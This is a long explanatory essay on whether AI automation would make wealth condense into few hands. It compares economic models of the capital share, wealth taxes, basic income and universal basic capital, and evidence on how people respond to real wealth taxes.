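Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because as owners accumulate capital, each unit of it earns less and workers become more valuable. For example, a third hammer adds little to a workshop when people have only two hands.

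The strength of this correction depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap capital and labour for each other. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Capital and labour are gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

Take a workshop in which ten workers and ten machines produce $1 million a year. A machine costs $100,000 and earns its owner $40,000 a year before wear and tear, and each worker earns $60,000. The owners then buy 90 more machines, while the number of workers stays the same. With the standard formula for a constant elasticity, the results are:

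| Elasticity of substitution | Output per year | Income per machine | Pay per worker | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | $1.00 million | $40,000 | $60,000 | 40% |
| 0.5 (complements) | $1.56 million | $1,000 | $146,000 | 6% |
| 1 | $2.51 million | $10,000 | $151,000 | 40% |
| 2 (substitutes) | $3.48 million | $24,000 | $112,000 | 68% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | $4.60 million | $40,000 | $60,000 | 87% |

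When the owners have ten times as many machines, their total income from them falls from $400,000 to less than $100,000 if the elasticity is 0.5, but rises almost sixfold if it is 2.

Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that if it did, capital could have sustained growth on its own and each new technology would have permanently raised the growth rate, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries. As contrary evidence, Piketty noted that Britain and France had both less capital and a lower capital share in the mid-20th century. Housing is one of several possible explanations. Without it, and with a proper allowance for depreciation, the amount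 of capital and the capital share moved in opposite directions.

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean a state in which capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute. This would raise the elasticity above 1. People might still work, and might even be very well paid. In the table, pay nearly doubles at an elasticity of 2, while the labour share falls from 60% to 32%.

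Higher pay would not keep wealth from condensing, however, because the equalising force is the ratio of saved wages to total wealth. At an elasticity of 2, a tenfold increase in the stock of machines raises pay by 86%, so the ratio falls by about four fifths.

### From a Gini coefficient of 0.42 to 0.95

Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75 as wages became negligible. Their wealth coefficient is probably too low. They first gave 0.83, from a bank report that has since been withdrawn, and the household survey behind the affine wealth model gives 0.86 for 2016.

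In practice, rich and poor households own different assets. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. The richest 1% of households owned 54% of public shares in 2023 and the poorest half owned 1%, which implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.90. Ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated. Since AI would mainly raise the earnings of companies, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

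A Gini coefficient of 0.95 does not by itself mean that wealth has condensed. The coefficient would also be 0.95 if 5% of households owned all the wealth in equal shares. In the United States, that would be 6.5 million households, each with a negligible share of the total.

### Four conditions for inequality to level off

Inequality would stay at that level, according to Trammell and Patel, if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. Each condition corresponds to a term in the condensation models:

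| Condition | In the models | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same tax rate | No redistribution (φ = 0), unless people get the revenue back in equal shares | Lower tax rates for the rich act as a lead in returns |
| No shocks | No volatility (σ = 0) | Luck alone makes wealth condense when φ is zero |
| Same saving rate | Fortunes with equal returns grow equally fast | High savers pull ahead permanently |
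| Same return | Everyone has the same average return m | Owners with a lasting lead pull ahead |

If all four held, every fortune would grow at the same rate, so relative wealth would never change and the economy would move neither towards condensation nor away from it.

Trammell and Patel expect the third and fourth conditions to fail. Going by the models, failure of the second alone would be enough. Economists in Piketty's tradition, by contrast, see shocks as equalising, because wars and spendthrift heirs destroy old fortunes. Both views are right, but about different shocks. Losses of that kind work like redistribution, while investment luck makes fortunes more unequal. A more stable world with ordinary investment risk would therefore lose the equalising shocks and keep the ones that increase inequality.

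If returns under full automation are many times higher than 5%, as Trammell and Patel expect, differences in saving would also matter more than they do now. Suppose one family reinvests 90% of its capital income while the average owner reinvests 80%. At a return of 10% a year, the family's wealth grows 1 percentage point faster than average, and preventing condensation requires redistributing 0.2% of wealth a year at a volatility of 16%. At a return of 50%, the family's wealth grows 5 points faster than average, and the required redistribution rises to 3.7% a year.

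Attitudes to risk could produce a lead even among people with equal saving rates and equally good advice. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to risk in order to maximise the long-run growth of a fortune. Suppose shares return 4 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a volatility of 20%. Volatility reduces compound growth by half its square, so a fortune held entirely in shares grows 2 points a year faster than the safe asset. A fortune half in shares grows 1.5 points faster, and one that borrows to hold twice as much in shares as its own value grows no faster at all. Over a long enough time, those who invest close to the Kelly rule would own almost everything. The differences are small at first, and after a century the fully invested fortune would typically be only 1.6 times as large as the half-invested one.

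### Private firms, new fortunes and poor countries

Trammell and Patel expect the rich to keep earning more mainly because of their access to private companies. Young firms supply a large part of each year's growth, and most are private while they grow fastest. When the essay appeared, a sovereign investor could buy into Elon Musk's company xAI, but an ordinary American retirement account could not directly. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in the essay's latest data.

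One explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. Large investors can afford to examine it closely, so they will pay more for the company than the public would. Wealth concentration could then reinforce itself, because companies go public to reach more investors and would have little reason to bear the cost of listing if a few people held nearly all wealth.

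Small savers can still invest in some private companies indirectly. Anyone who owns shares in Microsoft, for example, has a stake in OpenAI. AI might also make private companies easier to value or cheaper for small savers to buy into. Trammell and Patel argue that the gap in returns depends on whether financial services improve faster than ownership shifts to private companies, and they doubt that it would close entirely.

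New companies also limit inequality across generations, because part of the value they create goes to founders and early employees who were not rich before. This reduces old fortunes' share of total wealth, much as saving from wages does. If new founders' stakes came to 0.5% of all wealth a year, old fortunes' share would shrink at that rate. Founders' stakes are very unequal, so they also create new large fortunes. If AI systems founded the companies, the owners of those systems would receive the stakes, and this source of turnover would disappear.

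Countries could lose a similar equalising force. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, by importing equipment and methods that made their underused labour more productive. If labour were no longer needed, a country's income per person would depend mainly on the capital it started with. Natural resources would help only some countries, since income from these resources is about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

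### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share a great deal but objects that a rise towards 100% needs much stronger assumptions: either machines replace people perfectly in every task, or capital accumulates without limit.

Accumulation continues only while the next machine earns enough to cover depreciation and the return savers require. In the workshop, with an elasticity of 2, the yearly income per machine falls from $40,000 towards $16,000 as machines are added, but never below it. If depreciation and the required return together come to 10% of a machine's price, or $10,000 a year, owners never have a reason to stop buying. But rapid progress makes equipment obsolete sooner, which raises depreciation. If depreciation is 30% a year and savers require 3%, a machine has to earn $33,000 a year.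 The workshop then stops growing at about 20 machines, with a capital share of just under half.

This is a strong objection to a labour share of exactly zero. Even perfect substitution would not by itself bring the share to zero, because in the standard formula that happens only as machines multiply. But the 30% figure fits AI chips better than buildings or power plants, and robots that build robots could raise the return on new machines. Albrecht allows for capital shares of 50%, 60% or 70%, which may be enough for wealth to condense. In the worked economy, a capital share of 70% would leave saved wages at 0.6% of wealth a year, below the 0.8% needed to offset a lasting lead of 2 points. If owners instead differed only in luck, the Pareto exponent would be about 1.5 and wealth would not condense.

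A related objection is that the tasks machines cannot do, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links", limit total output. In their model, automation speeds up growth only slowly, because even when machines do most tasks, the rest depend on human labour, which improves slowly.

Whether the labour share then falls depends on the pace of automation. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines already do most of them. The ratio of labour income to capital income is then roughly proportional to capital per worker times the square of the fraction of tasks left to people. If capital per worker grows by 6% a year, people can lose 3% of their remaining tasks each year without a fall in the labour share. In general, the highest rate of task loss that doesn't lower the labour share is the growth rate of capital per worker times 1 minus the elasticity.

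If people lose 5% of their remaining tasks a year instead, a labour share of 60% falls to 17% after 50 years and to 3% after a century. Wages still rise, eventually by about 2% a year, but wealth grows by 6%, which violates Astuti's condition that labour income keep pace with wealth. Slower automation could thus prevent condensation without a tax, as long as some tasks always remained for people. If machines took over the last task on a definite date, as in full automation, no growth of capital could preserve the labour share.

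The elasticity may change over time. *AI and Scale* (2026) models AI systems that are expensive to train and cheap to run, so large firms adopt them first. It projects that by 2035 computer vision will be automating work in 23% of US firms, which account for 60% of employment. The labour share first falls and then recovers, as the elasticity between labour and AI drops from above 1 to below it. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to move in the opposite direction. However, the projection covers only one technology, and people displaced from one kind of task can still move to others, which they could not do under full automation.

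### Who pays a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a global, progressive tax on capital. Albrecht replies that workers would bear it for as long as they still earned wages. Savers who insist on a fixed after-tax return will reduce their capital holdings until the pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax. With fewer machines, workers are less productive, so their wages fall.

Suppose the workshop's machines lose 15% of their value a year and savers require a 5% return after tax. With an elasticity of 2 and no tax, the workshop grows to 360 machines and each worker earns $180,000. A 29% tax on the net return raises the required pre-tax return to 7%, so the number of machines falls to 160 and pay falls to $132,000. The tax raises $32,000 per worker, less than the $48,000 each loses in pay, so workers are worse off even if they receive all the revenue.

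Wealth still becomes less concentrated. The tax collects 2% of wealth a year, all of which is redistributed if workers receive equal payments and save them. Annual wages also rise from 5% to 8% of the value of the machines, because the stock of machines shrinks more than pay does. Albrecht's argument therefore concerns workers' living standards and does not show that a capital tax fails to reduce inequality. During the transition, a government might have to choose between raising those living standards and reducing inequality.

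The size of the loss depends on how savers behave. Albrecht considers a fixed required return a reasonable long-run benchmark but acknowledges that it may not hold. Rich people who save to outrank each other might keep saving whatever the tax, in which case owners would bear more of it. An international agreement would stop capital from moving to lower-tax countries, but Albrecht points out that it could not stop people from saving less. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because saving would drive growth in an automated economy. They think the tax is still worthwhile if one wants to limit inequality.

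### Would people still pay for human work?

The technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects people to keep earning because other people want what humans make. Farming employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, and nobody could have foreseen most of the kinds of work that replaced it. Thompson expects human art to become more valuable as AI art becomes common. He also doubts that inequality would matter much if robots met every material need.

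Trammell made this argument more exact in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose machine-made goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. Machine-made goods become plentiful, while the supply of human services stays at one unit per person. In Trammell's formula, people spend 9% of their budget on human services when they each have one unit of machine-made goods. That share rises to 52% at five units and 99% at ten, because by then extra machine-made goods add almost no satisfaction. Even a mild taste for human work could therefore raise the labour share towards 100%.

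Trammell nevertheless expects the share to fall. Other things will stay scarce too, such as land, and some uses of capital, such as weapons or lawsuits, keep their value because they depend on having more than one's rivals. Time is also limited, so a human performance has to compete with other ways to spend the evening. Most importantly, machines can invent new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and eventually spend everything on songs, but people bought new goods such as cars and smartphones instead.

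The recent past partly supports Trammell's side. Trammell cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Yet the US labour share has fallen as the country has become richer, because new technology kept creating uses for capital. People's willingness to pay for human work as such has not been fully tested, however, because machines have never been able to do everything else.

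Wealth condensation also depends on who earns the labour income. Thompson's main example is podcasting, in which one person can reach millions of listeners at almost no extra cost. Such work could keep the labour share high while most people earned nothing from it, so it would do little to limit inequality. Care, teaching or live music in small venues would spread the income more widely. Trammell similarly notes that pay for a few top entertainers could hold up the labour share while typical wages shrank relative to the economy.

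Thompson's point about abundance is harder to dismiss for consumption. But people with neither wages nor capital would still need someone to give them the means to buy anything.

### Who would own the machines?

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the scenario relies on unstated assumptions that are unlikely to all be true. It assumes that humans survive and thrive, that they remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions among minds far more capable than their own, and that property rights hold at any scale. If all this is true and governments redistribute little, Mowshowitz agrees that inequality grows without limit and calls the conclusion "basic math". Thompson also finds it odd that AI would become so capable and yet remain under human control and the property laws of 2025.

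Condensation models do not require the owners to be human. If AI systems could own property, started with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would own half of all wealth after about 90 years. Whether wealth had condensed would depend on how many separate owners the AI systems were, but the human share would shrink towards zero either way. A tax and payout that covered AI owners could slow this if governments could still collect the tax.

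Insecure property has a less predictable effect. Occasional seizures of large fortunes could prevent condensation if a government divided the wealth equally, but if a new ruler kept it, wealth would condense at once. Trammell and Patel present a stable world, in which people can control what they leave to their descendants, as a condition rather than a certainty.

Redistribution by vote also requires voters to keep some power after their labour has lost its value. Trammell and Patel suggest that this power could come from people's ability to do damage, which may remain widespread. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that this ability would fade along with people's economic role, and Mowshowitz agrees. If they are right, voters would have to set up redistribution before the labour share had fallen very far.

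### The evidence up to 2026

American workers received 53.8% of business output in the last quarter of 2025, the lowest share in the government's series, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS 2026). Bayraktar cites 54.1% for the following quarter. The August release, BLS (2026), shows labour costs per unit of output rising at a yearly rate of 1.3% in the second quarter, and its pay figures imply that consumer prices rose at about 6%. The labour share therefore fell again, unless businesses raised their own prices far more slowly than that.

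The economist Joel Prakken disagrees about the longer trend. More than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, Prakken finds no decline in labour's share of income "when correctly measured". The measure matters because labour's share of gross output also falls when equipment wears out faster. Trammell and Patel cite a depreciation rate of 30% a year for AI chips, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general. Owners cannot keep or reinvest the money they spend replacing chips, so a fall in labour's gross share overstates their gain.

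Even taken at face value, the decline in the labour share would have only a small effect on wealth condensation. In the worked example, a drop from 60% to 54% would eventually lower the Pareto exponent from 1.94 to 1.84.

The richest 1% of households held 50.2% of corporate shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, according to Federal Reserve figures that Bayraktar reports. If AI doubled the value of all shares and left other assets unchanged, the richest 1% would hold about 37% of household wealth instead of 32.5%. That would be a large increase in inequality, but a one-time increase is not enough for wealth to condense.

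In Bayraktar's pessimistic scenario, automation cuts the earnings of low-skilled workers by 78% and raises those of high-skilled workers by 42%, while total consumption falls by half. In the optimistic scenario, total consumption rises by 18% and the capital stock by 63%, but low-skilled households with little wealth still consume 17% less than they would without automation.

At the level of automation in the pessimistic scenario, total consumption is almost twice as high if AI helps displaced workers move up into skilled jobs as it is if AI pushes them down. Bayraktar's placement of the United States near the boundary between the scenarios is tentative, because modest changes to either of two assumptions would move the country across it. These assumptions, chosen to test the model, are that each dollar of AI profits costs exposed workers 2.5 cents and brings other workers half a cent.

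## Taxes, basic income and shared ownership in two models of 2026

The condensation models represent redistribution as a single yearly rate, but a government has to choose what to tax and how to pay out the revenue. In Wossnig's 2026 simulation, a wealth tax of 1% a year makes household wealth nearly equal, while an income tax combined with a basic income barely changes the distribution. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey proposals for redistribution and conclude that once machines can do all work, only policies that spread the ownership of computers and robots, or the income from them, will keep reducing inequality.

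Neither work settles whether such policies would prevent condensation. The simulated wealth tax has a much larger effect than its revenue can explain, and the survey assumes that without new policies, capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now. Trammell and Patel instead expect wealth inequality to keep growing, and they argue that even a tax with equal payouts to everyone could leave a few people owning all capital.

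### From an exchange rule to measured returns

An earlier version of Wossnig's simulation used a kinetic exchange rule to concentrate wealth. Wossnig dropped the rule because it had concentration built in, so the results could not show what causes concentration. The new version uses the fading return differences described earlier, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

The economy consists of 2,000 households, a firm, a state and the rest of the world. Each year the firm produces goods with workers and machines and pays out wages and profits. Households spend 85% of their labour income, 35% of their capital income and 3% of the value of their shares, and they buy new shares with what is left. The state collects taxes, may pay a basic income, and puts any surplus into shares. Someone in the model receives every payment, so money cannot appear or vanish. About 2% of households die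 each year, and newcomers with little wealth take their place.

Automation raises the share of tasks that machines do from 50% to about 95%, and capital grows from about 3 years' output to 8–10 years' output. Workers are still necessary because the elasticity of substitution is 0.6. In an extended version with separate robots and AI, labour still receives about 40% of income after automation, even if no new tasks for people appear.

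Wossnig reads the results after 600 periods, which amount to 600 years because the model's rates are yearly. Without a government, wealth becomes very unequal but does not condense:

| Standard deviation of return differences | Share of the richest 1% | Gini coefficient in the simulation | Gini coefficient from Bouchaud and Mézard's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 12% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 5 points | 24% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
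| 7 points | 39% | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The last column again treats these differences as extra luck and assumes redistribution of 1.5% a year from all sources, mainly saved wages. This single rate reproduces all three results, so without taxes this detailed economy behaves much like Bouchaud and Mézard's one-line equation.

### Why a 1% wealth tax does so much

The agreement ends when Wossnig adds a wealth tax. The next table compares the simulation with the same formula, on the generous assumption that the state pays out all the revenue equally and households save every dollar of it:

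| Wealth tax, per year | Gini coefficient in the simulation | Gini coefficient from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The Gini coefficient would fall to 0.19 only if the gap between each household's wealth and the average shrank by more than 10% a year. The revenue from a 1% tax is not enough to do that.

The most likely explanation is that ℓ rises because its denominator, private wealth, becomes small. Households pay part of the tax in shares, which the state keeps, so the state eventually owns most of the capital. Because people still earn wages, they save a large amount each year compared with the little they own.

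State ownership cannot fully explain this result, though. A 30% income tax with a basic income also leaves the state as majority owner, yet household wealth still has a Gini coefficient of 0.58. Either the wealth tax leaves far less in private hands, or the way the simulation transfers shares adds to the effect. Wossnig acknowledges that the contrast between the two taxes is "partly a property of how this engine is built".

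The transfer is also unrealistically smooth. Shares pass to the state at book value, the accounting value of the underlying capital. Owners do not have to find buyers, and no rush of sales to pay the tax pushes share prices down. Wossnig therefore calls the size of the effect an upper bound on what a real tax could achieve.

The income tax has a weak effect on wealth inequality partly because households spend most of the basic income it funds. If they save 15% of it, as they do of their wages, a payment of $1,000 adds only $150 to their wealth. The payment may still make a large difference to how they live, but a Gini coefficient for wealth doesn't measure that.

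That coefficient also leaves out the largest owner, the state. If the state holds more than half of all capital, Y₂ for the whole economy is above 0.25, which would count as condensation if the owner were a person. Whether it should count here depends on who controls the state's shares and who receives the dividends. A fund that pays every citizen equally spreads the income, but the power to vote the shares and choose the managers stays concentrated.

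A basic income also needs adequate tax revenue. In Wossnig's model, combining one with an income tax of only 15% raised public debt to about 420 times yearly output. No lender would finance such a debt, so the policy would have collapsed long before debt reached that level.

### When the AI belongs to someone abroad

Wossnig's extended version separates the machines from the AI model that runs on them. Competition drives down the return on machines, but the owner of the model can charge more than the service costs to provide. Wossnig sets this margin at a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13% of national output. A foreign owner collects the margin as a licence fee and uses it to buy shares in the country's economy.

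| Tax | Revenue, share of output | Foreign share of capital | Gini coefficient of household wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 69% | 0.544 |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% | 0.540 |
| 10% on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% | 0.535 |
| 30% on licence fees, paid out equally | 4.0% | 40% | 0.506 |
| Robot tax and AI revenue tax together | 5.2% | 48% | 0.531 |

An ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing, because the licence fee counts as a cost and leaves the firm with little taxable profit. A wealth tax on residents also raises nothing from the owner, who is not a resident.

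The Gini coefficient is a poor guide to wealth condensation when AI has a foreign owner. Household wealth is more unequal with a domestic owner, with a coefficient of about 0.60, because the profits stay in the country and go to its shareholders. With a foreign owner the coefficient is lower, but 69% of the capital is no longer domestically owned. Y₂ would be at least 0.48 if that owner were one company with one shareholder, but wealth might not have condensed at all if millions of people abroad owned the shares. Growiec and colleagues note that the same calculation of domestic inequality applies if autonomous AI systems are the owners, so inequality among people can fall while people as a group become poorer.

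The 69% foreign share of the capital depends on there being no foreign trade, which leaves the owner nothing to spend the fees on except domestic shares. If the owner took the fees entirely as exported goods, its share of the capital would fall to zero, but the country's output would end up roughly 25–30% lower because less money would stay for investment. The foreign share would reach 82% if the margin rose with automation to a quarter of output, while strong competition from freely downloadable models would push that share towards zero.

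The owner can avoid even the tax on AI revenue by booking the licence fee in a low-tax country, though not by moving the servers abroad. In Wossnig's model, making this easier under the combined taxes cut tax revenue from 7.6% to 5.3% of output and raised the foreign share of capital from 34% to 48%.

### Why a token tax might fade

A token tax is a charge on the use of AI models, measured in tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. Growiec and colleagues expect this tax to be the least effective of the policies they survey, because they think AI software will become so plentiful that it earns almost nothing.

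In this framework, production needs hardware (buildings, machines, computers and robots) and cognitive work, which people or AI can do. Hardware and cognitive work complement each other. Once AI can do all cognitive work, such work becomes abundant and hardware becomes scarce, so the owners of hardware receive almost all income.

Suppose cognitive work and hardware each earn half of all income today, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If cognitive work becomes ten times as abundant relative to hardware, its share of income falls from 50% to 9%, and at a hundred times it falls to 1%. The revenue from a 10% tax on AI services would then shrink from at most 5% of national income to 0.1%.

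Revenue from a token tax fades only if cognitive work keeps growing faster than hardware. Elsewhere in the same framework, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. Under their own formula, the share that goes to software would then stop falling, and the tax would keep raising money.

The two works disagree about which part of AI will earn a lasting income. In Wossnig's model, competition removes the return on hardware while software keeps its margin, so the tax that works is one on AI revenue. Growiec and colleagues assume that payments roughly follow what each input contributes to output, so something abundant cannot earn a permanent margin. The answer depends on how much competition there will be among AI developers, which both works assume rather than explain.

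They agree more closely on a charge per token. Wossnig cites the critic Dave Friedman, who points out that AI companies decide what counts as a token and that the price of a token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that pace, a fixed charge equal to 1% of the price this year would be twice the price next year.

### Basic income and universal basic capital

Growiec and colleagues describe a basic income as neutral for inequality by itself, since adding the same amount to everyone's income leaves the dollar gaps unchanged. It does narrow the relative gaps. If two people with incomes of $20,000 and $80,000 each receive another $50,000, the ratio between their incomes falls from 4 to 1.9. How the government funds the basic income has a larger effect, and a tax on capital income narrows the gaps most reliably in an automated economy. A 40% tax, with the revenue paid out equally, cuts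 the dollar gaps in capital income by 40%.

The basic income also has to grow with capital income. Suppose it starts at $10,000 while capital income averages $50,000 per person. If the payment grows by 2% a year and capital income by 6%, then after 50 years the payment is $27,000 and average capital income is $921,000. The payment falls from 20% of average capital income to 3%, although it buys more than before.

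A payment that grows more slowly than wealth stops holding back condensation, just as a lagging wage does. Growiec and colleagues point out that owners would have a reason to lobby for the payment to grow slowly.

Universal basic capital gives people shares instead of cash. A public fund might hold part of every large company and pay each resident an equal dividend. People could not sell their shares or acquire anyone else's, because otherwise the shares would soon end up with the rich. Growiec and colleagues favour this policy because it changes who owns capital and the dividends rise with profits without a government decision.

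However, the shares don't automatically remain the same fraction of all capital. For example, a fund might own 20% of all capital in an economy where companies earn 8% a year, retain half and pay out the rest. If residents spend their dividends while private owners reinvest theirs, the fund grows by 4% a year and private fortunes by 8%. After 50 years, the fund owns less than 4% of all capital. To limit this decline, it would have to reinvest part of its income or regularly receive new shares, and contributions of new shares would in effect be a tax on capital.

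A fund that did keep its 20% would limit condensation but not prevent it, because one person could still end up with nearly all of the other 80%. To prevent that, people would have to save enough of their dividends, or the state would have to slow the growth of the largest fortunes.

Growiec and colleagues do not consider this possibility because their baseline holds inequality within each type of capital constant. Their framework shows how a policy changes the income distribution for a given distribution of ownership, but not whether ownership would condense over time.

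The survey also covers permits to build computers and robots. A state would auction the permits and pay out the revenue equally. They act like a capital tax but are harder to evade because companies have to buy them before they build anything.

### A flat tax on consumption

In a note added to their essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel discuss a flat consumption tax, with the revenue split equally among everyone. The tax does not discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction of spending whether people spend now or later. But they write that in the long run it "still leads to complete capital concentration".

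An example shows when this is true. Everyone earns the same return and nobody has any luck. One person, the saver, spends a smaller fraction of their wealth each year than everyone else, who spend 4% including the tax. The tax takes a quarter of all spending, so at first it raises about 1% of total wealth a year. The table compares it with a flat wealth tax of 1%, assuming that people save their payouts in full:

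| The saver spends, per year | Saver's eventual share with the consumption tax | Saver's eventual share with the wealth tax |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of wealth | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 67% | 50% |
| 1% | 89% | 67% |
| Nothing | 100% | 75% |

The consumption tax takes nothing from wealth that its owner never spends. As the saver's share grows, total spending falls relative to total wealth, and so do the payouts. If the saver spends nothing, even a very high rate cannot make the payouts cover all of other people's spending, because the tax collects only part of that spending.

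If people spend their payouts, the saver ends up with everything under either tax. A flat wealth tax slows the growth of all fortunes equally, so it prevents this only if people save their payouts. Trammell and Patel therefore want a tax that takes a larger fraction from larger fortunes. If the saver who spends nothing paid 4 percentage points a year more than everyone else, the saver's lead would disappear even if everyone else spent their payouts.

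Their claim holds only if differences in people's saving or returns are permanent. If people differed only in luck, saved payouts worth 1% of wealth a year would give a Pareto exponent of about 1.8 at a volatility of 16%, and wealth would not condense. Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces income inequality, but less than a capital tax does. They reach this milder result by assuming that everyone saves the same fraction of income, which excludes the saver in the example.

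Trammell and Patel also consider a progressive consumption tax, but rich people could postpone spending in the hope that a later government would lower the rate. A minimum spending rule, like the 5% a year that American foundations must spend, would address the cause directly. In the example, requiring everyone to spend 4% would end the saver's lead. Trammell and Patel consider large inheritances an especially good target for taxation. About half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend, so taxing it discourages saving less than taxing the living would.

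The verdicts differ mostly because of what each work assumes about wages and the lifespan of fortunes:

| | Wossnig | Growiec and colleagues | Trammell and Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share after automation | About 40% without new tasks | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| Differences between owners | Gaps in returns that fade | Constant inequality of capital | Lasting gaps in saving and returns |
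| When an owner dies | A newcomer with little wealth takes their place | Not modelled | Heirs keep the fortune |
| Measure of success | Gini coefficient of household wealth | Spread of incomes after tax | Who owns capital in the long run |
| Favoured policies | Wealth tax, plus a tax on AI revenue if the owner is foreign | Basic capital, or a capital tax with an indexed basic income | Progressive capital tax |

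A fortune in Wossnig's economy lasts 50 years on average, which is too short for a dynasty to form. If return gaps of the same size were permanent and passed to heirs, preventing condensation among 130 million households would take redistribution of 29% a year, as calculated earlier. Wossnig's 1% wealth tax would therefore not be enough in Trammell and Patel's scenario, even if the simulation is right about the economy it describes.

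### How people respond to real wealth taxes

A tax prevents condensation only if owners pay it. Wossnig assumes that people hide little, so that a 1% tax reduces the wealth they declare by about 0.75%. Swiss evidence points to a far stronger response. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) compared cantons, which set their own wealth taxes, and found that cutting the tax rate by one percentage point raised declared wealth by at least 43% after six years.

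Much of the gap comes from differences in method. Wossnig's figure is based on bunching, the tendency of people to declare just less than the threshold for a higher tax. Bunching studies in Sweden and Colombia found responses of 0.3–2% per percentage point. Studies that followed taxpayers for several years after a reform found 14% in the Netherlands, 17–25% in Denmark and 32% in Catalonia. Brülhart and colleagues consider bunching less informative about the long run because people cannot control the value of their assets precisely enough to stay below a threshold.

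The difference would matter for a government trying to reach a particular redistribution rate. If each additional point of tax shrinks declared wealth in the same proportion, the tax collects the following percentages of what people really own:

| Change in declared wealth per percentage point of tax | 1% tax collects | 2% tax collects | 4% tax collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% (Wossnig's setting) | 0.99% | 1.97% | 3.9% |
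| 14% (Netherlands) | 0.88% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 25% (richest 1% in Denmark) | 0.80% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 43% (Switzerland) | 0.70% | 0.98% | 0.96% |

If wealth responded to taxation as it did in Switzerland, no tax rate would collect much more than 1% of wealth a year. That would be enough if luck alone drove inequality, but not if some owners had a permanent lead of 5 percentage points, in which case the tax would have to collect about 3.7%.

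A national tax with better enforcement should do better than the bottom row suggests. After the canton of Lucerne halved its wealth tax, people moving in accounted for 24% of the rise in declared wealth, higher house prices for 21%, and extra saving for at most 6%. The remaining half came from the financial assets of existing residents, and Brülhart and colleagues think most of these people had been hiding money. Swiss banks do not report their customers' holdings to the tax office, and moving to another canton is much easier than leaving the country.

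Some rich people do leave when wealth taxes rise. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) found that raising the top rate by one percentage point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%, but employment by only 0.02% and investment by only 0.07%. In Wossnig's simulation, which uses this estimate, capital flight hardly changes the results. Even at a 5% tax, only 7.6% of household wealth moves abroad, and counting it changes the Gini coefficient by about 0.01.

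The response in Norway was larger. After the government raised the wealth tax at the top, the share of affected households leaving the country rose from 0.2% a year to more than 2% in the year of the reform, according to *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025). Two fifths of those who left owned firms, and these firms' revenues fell by 12.6% on average compared with firms whose owners stayed. The two findings are compatible if most of the departures came in a single burst. If 2% left every year, almost a fifth of the affected households would be gone after a decade.

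Averages of this kind can also mislead about condensation, which depends on the largest fortunes. If 98% of rich households stay and pay but the richest one leaves for a country without a wealth tax, revenue barely changes, but the fortune most likely to dominate is no longer taxed. Measured inequality at home also falls, even though the fortune is no smaller.

Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile. Investors rarely ship factories abroad, but they can put all new investment elsewhere. If two countries start with equal capital, the return is 5% a year, and all new investment goes to the country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about ten years. At a return of 100% a year, which they use to illustrate very fast growth, this takes less than a year.

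Governments have mostly been giving up wealth taxes. Of the 13 members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, that had an annual wealth tax in 1995, only Switzerland, Norway, Spain and France still had one in 2018, according to Brülhart and colleagues. In November 2026, California voters rejected a one-time tax of 5% on fortunes above $1 billion, with 52% against, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, and only another popular vote can lift the ban.

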